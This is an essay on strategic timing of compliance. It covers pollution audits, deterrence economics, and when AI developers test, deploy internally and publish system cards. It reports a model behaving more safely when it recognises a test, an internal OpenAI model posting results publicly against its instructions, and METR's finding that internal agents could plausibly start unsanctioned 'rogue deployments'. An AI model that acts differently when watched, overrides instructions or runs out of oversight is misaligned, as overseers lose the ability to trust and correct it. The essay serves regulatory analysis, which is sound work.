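# Timing safety tests and releases to avoid scrutiny, and how to write rules that resist it

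## What it means to time compliance around an audit

For years, many monitors of particulate pollution in the United States ran only every sixth day, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found that the air around those monitors was dirtier on the unmonitored days.

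Strategic timing means choosing when or where to comply, test, release or disclose so that whoever checks sees better conduct than usual. It can arise wherever a rule always applies but somebody checks compliance only some of the time, as in pollution control, broadcasting, restaurant hygiene, banking and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) development. Anyone who writes such a rule, or judges whether it works, needs to know what they can infer from a passed check about conduct on the days when nobody checked.

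The regulated actor is the firm or public body that owes the duty and whose conduct somebody checks. An audit is a structured check of that actor by someone else that ends in a stated conclusion. An inspection is a single visit, sample or test during an audit. The compliance window is the period in which the actor's conduct counts towards the check. The regulator collects evidence in watched periods but not in unwatched ones, and the monitoring gap is the difference in the actor's conduct between the two. Measuring that gap requires a source independent of the regulator's monitor, such as a satellite, because the monitor is off during unwatched periods.

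In AI, people often use "audit" for any test by an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer more strictly, as rigorous evaluation and verification combined with deep access to non-public information. Here, an evaluation measures some property of a model or of the company that runs it, and a verification confirms a particular claim. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a growing field of partial assessments did.

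### Three manoeuvres

An actor can comply mainly when it is being watched. A factory might run its filters only on the day of the measurement, or a kitchen might do its one thorough clean on the morning of the inspection. The duty applies all year, but the actor meets it only on the days that produce evidence, so the record looks like full compliance. Any cue to when monitoring happens is enough, even without a published calendar. Zou cites studies of emissions that rise after sunset, when smoke is harder to see.

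An actor can also do everything a rule requires, even while the regulator is watching, but do it when or where few people will see it. A broadcaster that owes a set number of hours of local news could air them at four in the morning. A company that must publish a safety finding could put it in an annex to a long document and release it on a public holiday. Both duties exist so that the information reaches an audience, but a regulator who counts only hours or documents will find nothing missing.

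An actor can also choose a release or disclosure date that avoids a duty or attention. Many duties begin with a trigger, such as a launch or a serious accident, that obliges the actor to test, retest or disclose. Others begin on a legal date, and the law may exempt whatever was in place before then or treat it more leniently (lawyers call this grandfathering). A product that goes on sale a week before the date can then escape a test it would have faced a week later, without anyone breaking a rule at any point. AI developers have room to choose dates this way. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, though this doesn't show that they have misused that influence.

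The manoeuvres need separate names because the remedies differ. Surprise inspections work against a factory that cleans up for the monitor, but not against a company that releases news at four in the morning or brings a launch forward by a week.

### What falls outside the definition

Strategic timing produces true readings. The filter in an air monitor holds the particles that were in the air on the scheduled day. Falsification produces an invented figure or a swapped sample, which an auditor can catch by comparing the record with the thing it describes. The same comparison would find no error in a strategically timed record. Volkswagen's diesel cars were a borderline case between the two. Their software recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted. The reading was true of the car on the test bench, but the company's claim about the car on the road was false.

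Honest scheduling is harder to tell apart from timing meant to avoid scrutiny, because tests cost money and have to happen at some time. According to 1993 EPA figures reported by Zou, a particulate monitoring site cost roughly $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement. For AI, Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance could cost $300,000 to $600,000. A firm that tests once, when the product is finished, may be doing so only to save money or also because the timing favors its result, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which.

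An audit conclusion can also go out of date without anybody planning it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how, once an AI system is in use, the data it receives drift away from the data its developer tested it on, users adapt to its answers, and people find uses for it that nobody foresaw. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. So a monitoring gap shows that conduct differed between watched and unwatched periods, but not whether anyone intended the difference. Inferring a motive from the gap requires ruling out everything else that changed on the same timetable.

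Strategic timing is done by the firm. A separate problem is that an AI model may itself recognise a test and behave more safely during it, a capability that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, calls evaluation awareness.

### The life of an AI model, and who can test it

The models behind today's chatbots use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. During training, the developer adjusts the weights, first using huge amounts of text and other data, then using narrower material that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A snapshot is any fixed, identifiable version of the model, whether saved during training or already on sale.

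Outsiders can rarely test anything during training. Apollo Research argues that third parties should routinely assess training runs, including the intermediate checkpoints and the signals that reward or penalise the model. OpenAI took a first step in November 2026 with a pilot of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company, in principle with access close to an employee's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models while they are still in training.

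A company's staff often use a model to write code or do research long before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, describes the risks during this period. Employees can misuse the model, thieves can steal its weights, and a model working as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, can pursue goals that nobody gave it. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. METR asked developers to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

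Developers do most of this testing themselves, but they have begun to give outsiders access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to give METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models write before answering. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) proposes a law requiring a fixed wait. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a minimum period, 10 days at first and possibly 90 later. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang argues that a rule stopping it would give developers an incentive to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

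Testing before release involves more people. The developer runs automated question sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes both at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Specialist evaluators work under agreements with the developer, often in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation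 often needs at least 20.

Until recently, outside testers often examined only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the results appear in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, though NPR found that there can be little detail about how testers reached them.

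Once a model is released, anyone who can use it can test it. Outside researchers and ordinary users get what Vadlamani and colleagues class as black-box access, meaning they see the model's inputs and outputs. The developer's own teams have white-box access, which includes the weights and the training process, and contracted auditors and regulators usually have something in between. Outsiders see less of how the model works but may see behaviour that never came up in a controlled test. They also have an advantage unrelated to access, because a researcher with an ordinary account can look like any other customer to the developer.

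After release, the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again after significant changes, such as when a model gains web search or can take in longer documents. But Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them. Some changes are silent updates, which affect behaviour without a public version name and date, so a researcher who tested the system in May may not know that a different one is running in June.

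When a developer retires a model, it withdraws the model from service. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, outside testing then ends, and no outsider can repeat an old test unless the developer keeps the snapshot available. The weights may well still exist, and METR points out that withdrawing a model from public service does not remove the risk that someone steals them.

### When one moment is evidence about another

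All these tests are samples. Somebody looks at a model or a factory for a few days and draws a conclusion about the rest of the year. Strategic timing can spoil that conclusion only if the actor can tell the sampled moments from the others and can change its conduct between them. If it can do both, the sample is evidence only about the sampled moments, unless we make some further assumption.

Suppose a regulator watches a share *s* of the year, and the actor's conduct, measured on any scale, is better by an amount *g* in watched periods than in unwatched ones. The regulator's record then overstates average conduct over the year by (1 − *s*) × *g*. If the regulator watches one day in six, the error is five-sixths of *g*. If it tests for one week in a year of service, the error is 51/52 of *g*. Taking more measurements on the watched days makes the regulator surer about those days but doesn't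 reduce this error. More data reduces ordinary sampling error because chance decides what falls into the sample, whereas here the actor behaves differently when it is being sampled.

A regulator can make the moments indistinguishable to the actor by picking the inspection date at random and keeping it secret, although it may publish the odds. The actor may still behave badly, but it cannot choose to behave worse on unwatched days because it doesn't know which they are. The inspected days will therefore show bad conduct about as often as it occurs. The regulator also has to hide any other cues that would reveal an inspection. For example, an evaluator who logs in through an account that the AI company issued for evaluations reveals the test. Brundage and colleagues want sensitive tests to run in secure environments where the company can neither observe nor influence them.

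Announcing a test date can be harmless if what is being tested can't change in time. A furnace that takes a week to shut down gives much the same reading on an announced day as on any other. Zou found large monitoring gaps especially in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so have room to adjust. In AI, the weights of a snapshot are fixed, and matching hashes show that the model tested is the one in service. But the filters, instructions and monitoring around it can change within hours. This is why Brundage and colleagues, from their second level of assurance upwards, have auditors confirm that the model and systems they examined are the ones the company deploys.

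The same paper sorts what an auditor examines by how fast it changes. It assigns a review once or twice a year to governance and safety culture, which change slowly, and continuous automated monitoring to a model's configuration and its behaviour in service, which change fast. The sorting is meant to keep findings from going out of date, but it is just as useful against strategic timing, because a firm cannot build a safety culture in the two weeks before an audit. The firm can rewrite the policy document that describes its safety culture in that time, so the auditor has to examine the culture itself.

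Tests of AI models before release mostly fail the first condition, because the developer gives the evaluators access and so knows when they are at work. Often it also has a large say in the dates. Whether a good result is good evidence about the model in service six months later therefore depends on what the developer can change in between, and on whether somebody confirms that it made no such changes. Even if the test dates are drawn perfectly at random and kept secret, the results are evidence only about the period the dates were drawn from. Tests on random days between January and June are poor evidence about a system that the developer changed in July.

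An actor that can tell when it is being watched and adjust its behaviour may still behave the same throughout. Anyone relying on that is making an assumption about the actor's incentives, which is less safe the more the actor would gain by behaving differently when unwatched.

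## Working out what an actor gains by timing

An actor's gain from behaving differently when unwatched depends on five quantities, each of which a rule-writer can usually estimate at least roughly. The actor saves *b* each week it doesn't comply. It pays a switching cost *k* each time it turns compliance on, for instance to restart equipment or call in extra staff. An inspection happens in any given week with probability *q* and detects a breach with probability *d*. Each detected week of non-compliance brings a fine *F*.

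Suppose a firm saves $20,000 a week by not complying, pays $15,000 for each switch and faces 4 inspections in 52 weeks. If it knows the dates, and they fall in separate weeks, it complies only in those 4 weeks. It saves 48 × $20,000 = $960,000, pays 4 × $15,000 = $60,000 for switching, and ends the year $900,000 better off than if it had complied throughout. Inspectors never find a breach, so even a fine a hundred times larger would change nothing. Complying for an inspection week costs the firm $35,000 (the $20,000 it would have saved plus the $15,000 switch), so if the fine were lower than that, the firm would not comply in those weeks either and would pay the fine.

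Even frequent visits can leave timing profitable if the firm knows the dates. If the regulator came every second week, 26 times a year, the firm would still gain 26 × $20,000 − 26 × $15,000 = $130,000 by switching compliance on and off, and would be out of compliance for half the year.

Now suppose that the regulator makes the same number of visits on average but hides the dates, so that each week has a 1-in-13 chance of inspection. Every week then looks the same to the firm, so it either always complies or never does. If inspections catch every breach, a week of non-compliance saves $20,000 and costs *F*/13 on average, where *F* is the fine per detected week. Full compliance is cheaper once the fine exceeds $260,000, or $520,000 if inspections catch only half of breaches. In general, the fine has to exceed *b*/(*q* × *d*), where *b* is the weekly saving, *q* is the chance of inspection and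 *d* is the chance that an inspection catches a breach. This assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome.

Leaks undo much of this. If the firm learns of three of the four visits in advance, it can comply in those three weeks and not in the other 49, when it risks only one surprise inspection. It then saves $980,000, less $45,000 for switching, so full compliance is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $935,000.

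### Expensive switching protects the regulator

With four evenly spaced visits on known dates, the firm has 12 unwatched weeks between visits, and it saves $240,000 by not complying during them. If resuming compliance costs more than that, timing loses money, and the firm must choose between complying all year and never complying. Never complying saves $1,040,000 but brings four fines, so full compliance pays once each fine exceeds $260,000, the same threshold as for surprise visits. A regulator can therefore announce its inspections without losing deterrence if switching is expensive enough.

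This is a reason to prefer duties that need lasting investment over duties that a firm can meet by its conduct on the day. A kitchen can scrub its worktops on the morning of an inspection, but it can't put in a second sink. Investment also reduces what the firm saves each week by not complying, because once it has paid for the sink it gains little by not using it. The exception is equipment that is expensive to run. A factory with an excellent filter may still save money by turning it off overnight, so the rule-writer has to consider the running cost as well as the purchase price.

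### When the law limits the fine

These sums follow the economist Gary Becker's account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his account, people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. If *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* the punishment and *p* the probability of conviction, the offender's expected utility is *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*), where *U* measures how much a given income is worth to that person. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the expected utility and so reduces the number of offences.

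A risk-neutral offender responds only to *p* × *f*, the chance of conviction times the fine. Halving the chance and doubling the fine therefore leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. The fine itself costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives the money. With such offenders, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of a huge fine. Becker didn't think real offenders were risk-neutral. Judges had long held that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in his model means that offenders like risk. Rare but enormous punishments deter such people less than likelier, smaller ones.

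In his model, each person has one probability of conviction per offence. In the example, that probability is *q* × *d* only if the firm doesn't know the inspection dates.

Even with surprise inspections, regulators may be unable to impose or collect the fine that the formula calls for. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the field, gives several reasons. Statutes often cap penalties, a severe fine that regulators almost never impose can seem capricious, and no firm can pay more than it owns. Some large companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which further reduces the amount that regulators can collect.

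Yet firms often comply when fines are low and rare. In Connecticut, according to figures in the same survey, regulators issued notices for some 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. Winston Harrington, who collected these figures, offered an explanation in 1988 with a model in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. It inspects the good group rarely and fines it lightly, and inspects the bad group more often and fines it more. A firm in the good group that is caught violating moves to the bad one, and a firm in the bad group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning. Harrington assumes that a firm either complies or doesn't, that an inspection always reveals which, and that the firm minimises its costs over an unlimited future, giving later costs somewhat less weight.

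Firms with low compliance costs then always comply, and firms with very high costs never do. Firms in between violate while they are in the good group and comply while they are in the bad one. They comply in the bad group even if doing so costs more than the expected fine, because passing an inspection may also return them to the good group, where treatment is lighter. Economists call this extra incentive "leverage".

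Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students, who chose each round whether to comply. The chance of inspection was 20% in the good group, with a fine of 50 experimental dollars, and 50% in the bad group, with a fine of 300. In one version, compliance cost 200 a round and the expected fine in the bad group was only 150, so a student who considered only the current round would violate. But if a clean inspection gave a 90% chance of moving to the good group, then by their formula never complying cost a student in the bad group 1,500 in the long run, while complying until moved and violating afterwards cost about 877. If the chance of moving was only 10%, the second plan cost about 1,737, so never complying was better.

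The students' choices shifted in the predicted direction, but by much less. In the bad group, 37% of choices were violations when release was likely and 49% when it was unlikely, while the model predicts 0% and 100%. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the difference by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes lose them more money. The stakes were small, with median earnings of $12.75 for the session, and a company with a compliance department may calculate more carefully than a student.

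Harrington's scheme can produce strategic timing, because the firms in the middle comply while the regulator watches them closely and stop when it relaxes. With the experiment's figures and a high chance of release from the bad group, such a firm in the model spends 69% of its time in the good group, where it violates the rules. It complies only the other 31% of the time, but because most inspections take place in the bad group, the regulator would find it complying in about 53% of them. Partial compliance is better than none, but a regulator that treated its inspection results as an average would greatly overestimate how often the firm complies.

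Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment that shows the same weakness and one remedy. Alm and colleagues (1993) compared auditing future years with auditing past years after someone was caught cheating. People facing future audits could cheat until caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. Auditing past years prevented that escape and produced more compliance. It requires records that an auditor can still check, which exist for income but often not for smoke emitted last month.

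Leverage may not explain the Connecticut figures. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offer another explanation, in which the regulator tolerates breaches in one area in return for compliance in another. If compliance costs 15 in each of two areas and the maximum fine is 10, a regulator that punishes every breach gets no compliance. If it offers to overlook breaches in one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm accepts, because complying in one area costs 15 and two fines would cost 20. A regulator that has made such a bargain will find good conduct in the area where the firm agreed to comply, but this isn't evidence of good conduct in the rest of the firm.

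### Firms that make themselves harder to inspect

The formula assumes the regulator controls the chance of detection. In *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, Heyes (1994) lets the firm influence it too. A plant can add spotless areas just to occupy the inspector, or buy the surrounding land so that instruments outside the fence have to measure from farther away.

In the model, a risk-neutral firm spends money on preventing accidental discharges and on making discharges harder to detect. It chooses both amounts to minimise its total spending plus the expected fine. The expected fine is the probability of a discharge, times the probability of an inspection, times the probability that the inspection uncovers the discharge, times the fine. The crucial assumption is that concealment works less well against a thorough inspection than against a superficial one.

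More thorough inspections then make spending on concealment less effective, so the firm spends less on it, is more likely to be caught, and puts more effort into prevention. More frequent inspections and higher fines also make prevention more valuable, but they make concealment more valuable too, and if the firm conceals enough, its effort at prevention falls. Whether this happens depends on how steeply concealment reduces the chance of detection, and Heyes sees no general reason to rule it out. He recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than the usual theory would suggest, especially in industries where firms have a lot of control over how easy they are to inspect.

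In the 52-week example, a fine of $300,000 is high enough to make compliance the less expensive choice if surprise inspections catch every breach. Never complying would cost the firm four fines on average, or $1.2 million, against $1,040,000 for full compliance. If the firm can halve the detection rate, its expected fines fall to $600,000, and it could spend up to $440,000 a year on concealment before compliance became less expensive. Finding out the inspection dates is also worth money to the firm because it would reduce the expected fines.

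Heyes expects concealment to respond slowly to a change of policy because it is often built into a plant. More frequent inspections may produce a quick improvement that fades as firms replace their equipment with models that conceal more. A regulator that evaluates a new inspection schedule after six months could therefore call it a success too early.

### The same calculation for an AI developer

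An AI developer decides when to release a model and which safeguards to run on it once it is in service, and the two decisions need separate calculations.

The developer can change the filters, instructions and monitoring around a model within hours, so its switching cost for these safeguards is close to zero. Weakening them may save money every week, since filters use computing power and block some harmless requests from paying customers. With a switching cost of zero, the firm in the example would gain $960,000 instead of $900,000, and it could also profit from a gap of a single day. Changes to refusals trained into the weights are harder to time, because the developer would have to swap one snapshot for another and comparing hashes would reveal the swap. Protecting the weights against theft takes long preparation, so a developer that has this protection during an audit probably still has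 most of it a week later.

A rule can also make switching models harder. Under annawang's proposed waiting period, a developer that wanted to replace a tested model with a less careful one would have to wait before using the replacement. It could avoid the delay by filing both checkpoints in advance, but the auditor would then know about both.

The release decision involves much larger sums. Suppose that a model earns $5 million a week, that outside tests take four weeks, and that a successor will replace the model on a fixed date even if its release is delayed. Waiting for the tests then costs $20 million in lost sales, far more than the price of the tests themselves. If the law caps the fine for skipping them at $10 million, skipping them is profitable even if the regulator is certain to find out, so no inspection schedule can remove the incentive. If the chance of detection is one half,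 the fine and all other losses from exposure must total at least $40 million to offset the gain from skipping. The cost of delay also depends on whether rivals wait. A developer that waits alone may lose customers permanently, but a wait that applies equally to all developers changes their relative positions little.

A developer that launches before a legal duty takes effect has a simpler calculation to make, because it breaks no rule and faces no fine. It weighs the burden of the duty it avoids against the drawbacks of hurrying, such as faults that another month of work would have removed. More inspections wouldn't change the result, so the rule-writer has to change the duty itself.

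Concern for reputation can add to the deterrent effect of a capped fine, since no statute limits how many customers or employees a company can lose. Heyes notes in his survey that customers, employees and investors can influence a firm's compliance. Users and staff are also present on unwatched days, and may notice that a filter was off in March. However, a good test result also improves a developer's reputation, which gives it more reason to arrange one. Reputation therefore discourages timing only if outsiders have a fair chance of seeing the developer's ordinary conduct.

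### Firms that comply without much threat

All of this assumes that firms comply only when it pays, and many people who study regulation think that's wrong. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics attribute unexpectedly high compliance to social norms and to corporate cultures that encourage it.

The best-known figures come from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, followed 251 large mills in 28 states over 168 months. On average the mills discharged 38% of the oxygen-depleting waste and 31% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed, whereas a firm that minimised its costs in the simple way described above would discharge up to the limit. About 1% of mills were in violation in an average month, although regulators imposed only 39 fines for these violations in the whole period, half of them of $9,000 or less.

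But the mills did respond to fines. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, discharges in that state fell by about 7%, and mills already far below their limits cut theirs too. Shimshack and Ward attribute this mostly to the risk of accidental violations. Mills treat their waste with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, so discharges fluctuate. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed. A mill well below its limit can therefore still be fined, which gives it a reason to widen its safety margin when fines look more likely. The two economists conclude that ordinary incentives, rather than altruism, drive the changes in over-compliance. They don't try to explain why average discharges are so low to begin with, and norms and culture may be part of the reason.

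They also checked whether mills reported different discharges when an inspector was present, and found no evidence against honest reporting. We can learn little about timing from this, because the data are the mills' own monthly averages, which would hardly change if a mill ran better for one day. Mills would probably find timing difficult anyway, since the limits in the study apply to the whole month and a mill can't start up a basin of living microorganisms on the morning of a visit.

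High compliance rates in official records are even weaker evidence. Regulators usually list a firm as compliant until they can show that it isn't. According to Heyes, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 1979 that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

Still, the objection means that the calculation should be used to measure a firm's temptation, not to predict what the firm will do. Some managers would refuse to time their compliance however much they stood to gain. If pride, customers and fear of accidents together make each week of compliance worth $12,000 to the firm in the example, its weekly saving from non-compliance falls from $20,000 to $8,000. With hidden dates, a fine of just over $104,000 is then enough to deter it, down from $260,000. With known dates, it still gains $324,000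 by timing, and it would continue to gain until those other motives were worth $18,750 a week. Such motives therefore greatly reduce the fine a regulator needs when dates are secret, but they have to be very strong to remove the gain from timing when dates are published.

Such motives may also depend on how the regulator behaves. Heyes cites work by the economist Bruno Frey suggesting that coercion can make people less willing to do what they would otherwise have done voluntarily. That would be a reason not to treat every firm as a suspect, but not a reason to stop checking firms with good records. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found in data on the Clean Water Act that one more sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at firms that seldom violate. Those firms were no more sensitive to the threat of a sanction, but the regulator seldom had to carry it out, so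 maintaining the threat took few resources.

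## Finding the moments at which AI testing and release can be timed

A developer can time its conduct only if it chooses the date or knows when somebody will check. Many such moments occur during an AI model's development and use, and journalists, evaluators and companies have documented some of them. Often we know only that the developer had an opportunity, because it set the date. Sometimes the timing also had an effect, such as giving testers less time or giving the public a model before its safety report. To show intent, we would also need evidence of why the developer chose that date, which hardly any of the cases below include.

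### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When a journalist asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

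This is evidence of an effect, though from unnamed people, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid scrutiny. Press coverage, including Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), linked the change to competition. A company in a hurry may shorten every step of its work, including those that nobody outside would object to. An update to a familiar model also may not need six months.

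The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has experts grade AI developers on safety, includes a survey that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The survey asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks", so the longest access they gave was at most 15 working days. The evaluators' voluntary standard suggests 20. SecureBio had far less time with OpenAI's Astra model, at four days.

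How much a tester can do in a day depends on the access the developer gives. OpenAI told the institute that it had given some evaluators a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google said it had switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. Both let evaluators send more queries than paying customers can, but still capped the number, so a tester who has reached the cap can't make up for a short testing window by working faster.

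The developers also have some control over when and how results are published. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish their findings before release, and both OpenAI and Google have the final say over what their own system cards report. The companies could use this control to delay or soften a finding, though METR stated that OpenAI's review of one of its reports had not led it to change its conclusions or tone.

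Some outside reports do come out by launch day. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations by date, and the one of Claude Opus 5.5, done with Anthropic's cooperation, appeared on September 22, 2026, the day the model launched. By late November, the list had no entry for GPT-6 Astra. We can't infer anything about OpenAI from this, because OpenAI could have offered no access, but METR could also have had other priorities or not have finished. METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. An evaluator that needs nothing from the developer can choose its own dates, but it usually has to wait until the model is public.

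Waiting can change what an outside reviewer is able to conclude. In early 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research to be very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accepts that conclusion, but METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The evidence that persuaded it, including its own tests, came after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

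### Use inside the company

All these tests aim at public release, so they come too late to prevent harm during training or earlier use inside the company, as METR pointed out in January 2025. If the developer also keeps the model secret until launch, people outside the company bear a risk they don't know about.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that outside testers finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, which the survey defines as many teams having access for normal use. Another company said its outside tests were finished before broad internal deployment, so companies can choose the order. The institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. In response to a related question, OpenAI said it monitors its internal coding agents and is speeding up work on safeguards, since a model with strong hacking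 skills is a risk inside the company too.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what can happen during this period. The company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model it had built to work on its own for very long periods. The model then did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case, it was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on an internal channel, but it followed the contest's rules instead and posted them on a public site. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already used the method in their own entries, so an unreleased model had affected people outside the company, though harmlessly.

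OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. The company then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on July 20, 2026.

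OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. That is reasonable, and a rule against all internal use before testing would remove this way of finding faults. But OpenAI controlled when the public heard about the incidents. It had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. It described the incidents only after dealing with them, so outsiders heard about the model's success well before they heard about its faults. This order is not evidence of concealment, because a company has good reasons to fix a fault before describing it.

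Outsiders have begun to examine internal models too. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies' internal models and also drew on unpublished information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents in use at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind, and it wants periodic assessments like this across the industry. For now, they depend on the companies' agreement, so each company knows roughly when it is being assessed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models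 become more capable.

### Release day

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a late system card. Google launched the model without a card in late March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw the missing card as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, on April 16, and a longer report in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

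Google had told Fortune in the spring that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and in August it told Nolan that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. Much of the disagreement is over the word "preview", which Google had attached to the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises the next detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series becomes generally available. On that timetable, the detailed report wasn't late, although the public had the model for three weeks without a card and for about three months without the fuller report. The record doesn't show whether Google chose the label to delay these documents, and developers also use previews to find faults.

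A developer can publish a system card despite the label. OpenAI published a *GPT‑5.6 Preview System Card* for a preview, and Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 even though the model was not on general sale. According to *Overview*, a guide to Anthropic's card, it was the first system card published for such a model. The British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, which would make the label irrelevant. They also asked for a set timetable for reports, and for the names of outside testers and the exact dates of their tests.

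A developer can also decide that a model doesn't need a report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" and that other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. This argument is fair if reports are meant to describe new dangers, but less fair if they are meant to tell customers what they are using. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 and claimed to have run internal evaluations, but gave no details. xAI has since published at least one card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Meta launched its Muse Spark model on April 8, 2026, according to Axios, and Meta (2026) dated its safety and preparedness report April 28, though it may have published something shorter at launch.

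It is hard to say how often cards come out late, because the available counts record whether a card exists, not when it appeared. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In January 2026, 498 of them had some kind of card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Coverage is poorer elsewhere. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper about child sexual abuse material, reviews 14 widely used image and video generators and lists Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma among those without a public card. The researchers add that a generator with missing documents may still have safeguards. For AI agents, University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that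 only four of the agents in its index have their own system card.

A regulator could easily measure how late a model's card is by recording when the public could first use the model and when the card appeared. California law already requires developers to publish a transparency report at or before the deployment of any new or substantially modified frontier model, according to National Law Review.

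A model card published on time may still describe a slightly different model from the one released. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained Gemini 3.1 Pro further between the final safety tests and the release, making very minor changes that the summary in the model card didn't mention. Google said it gives more detail in its full safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it regards as its last new flagship for these purposes. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested.

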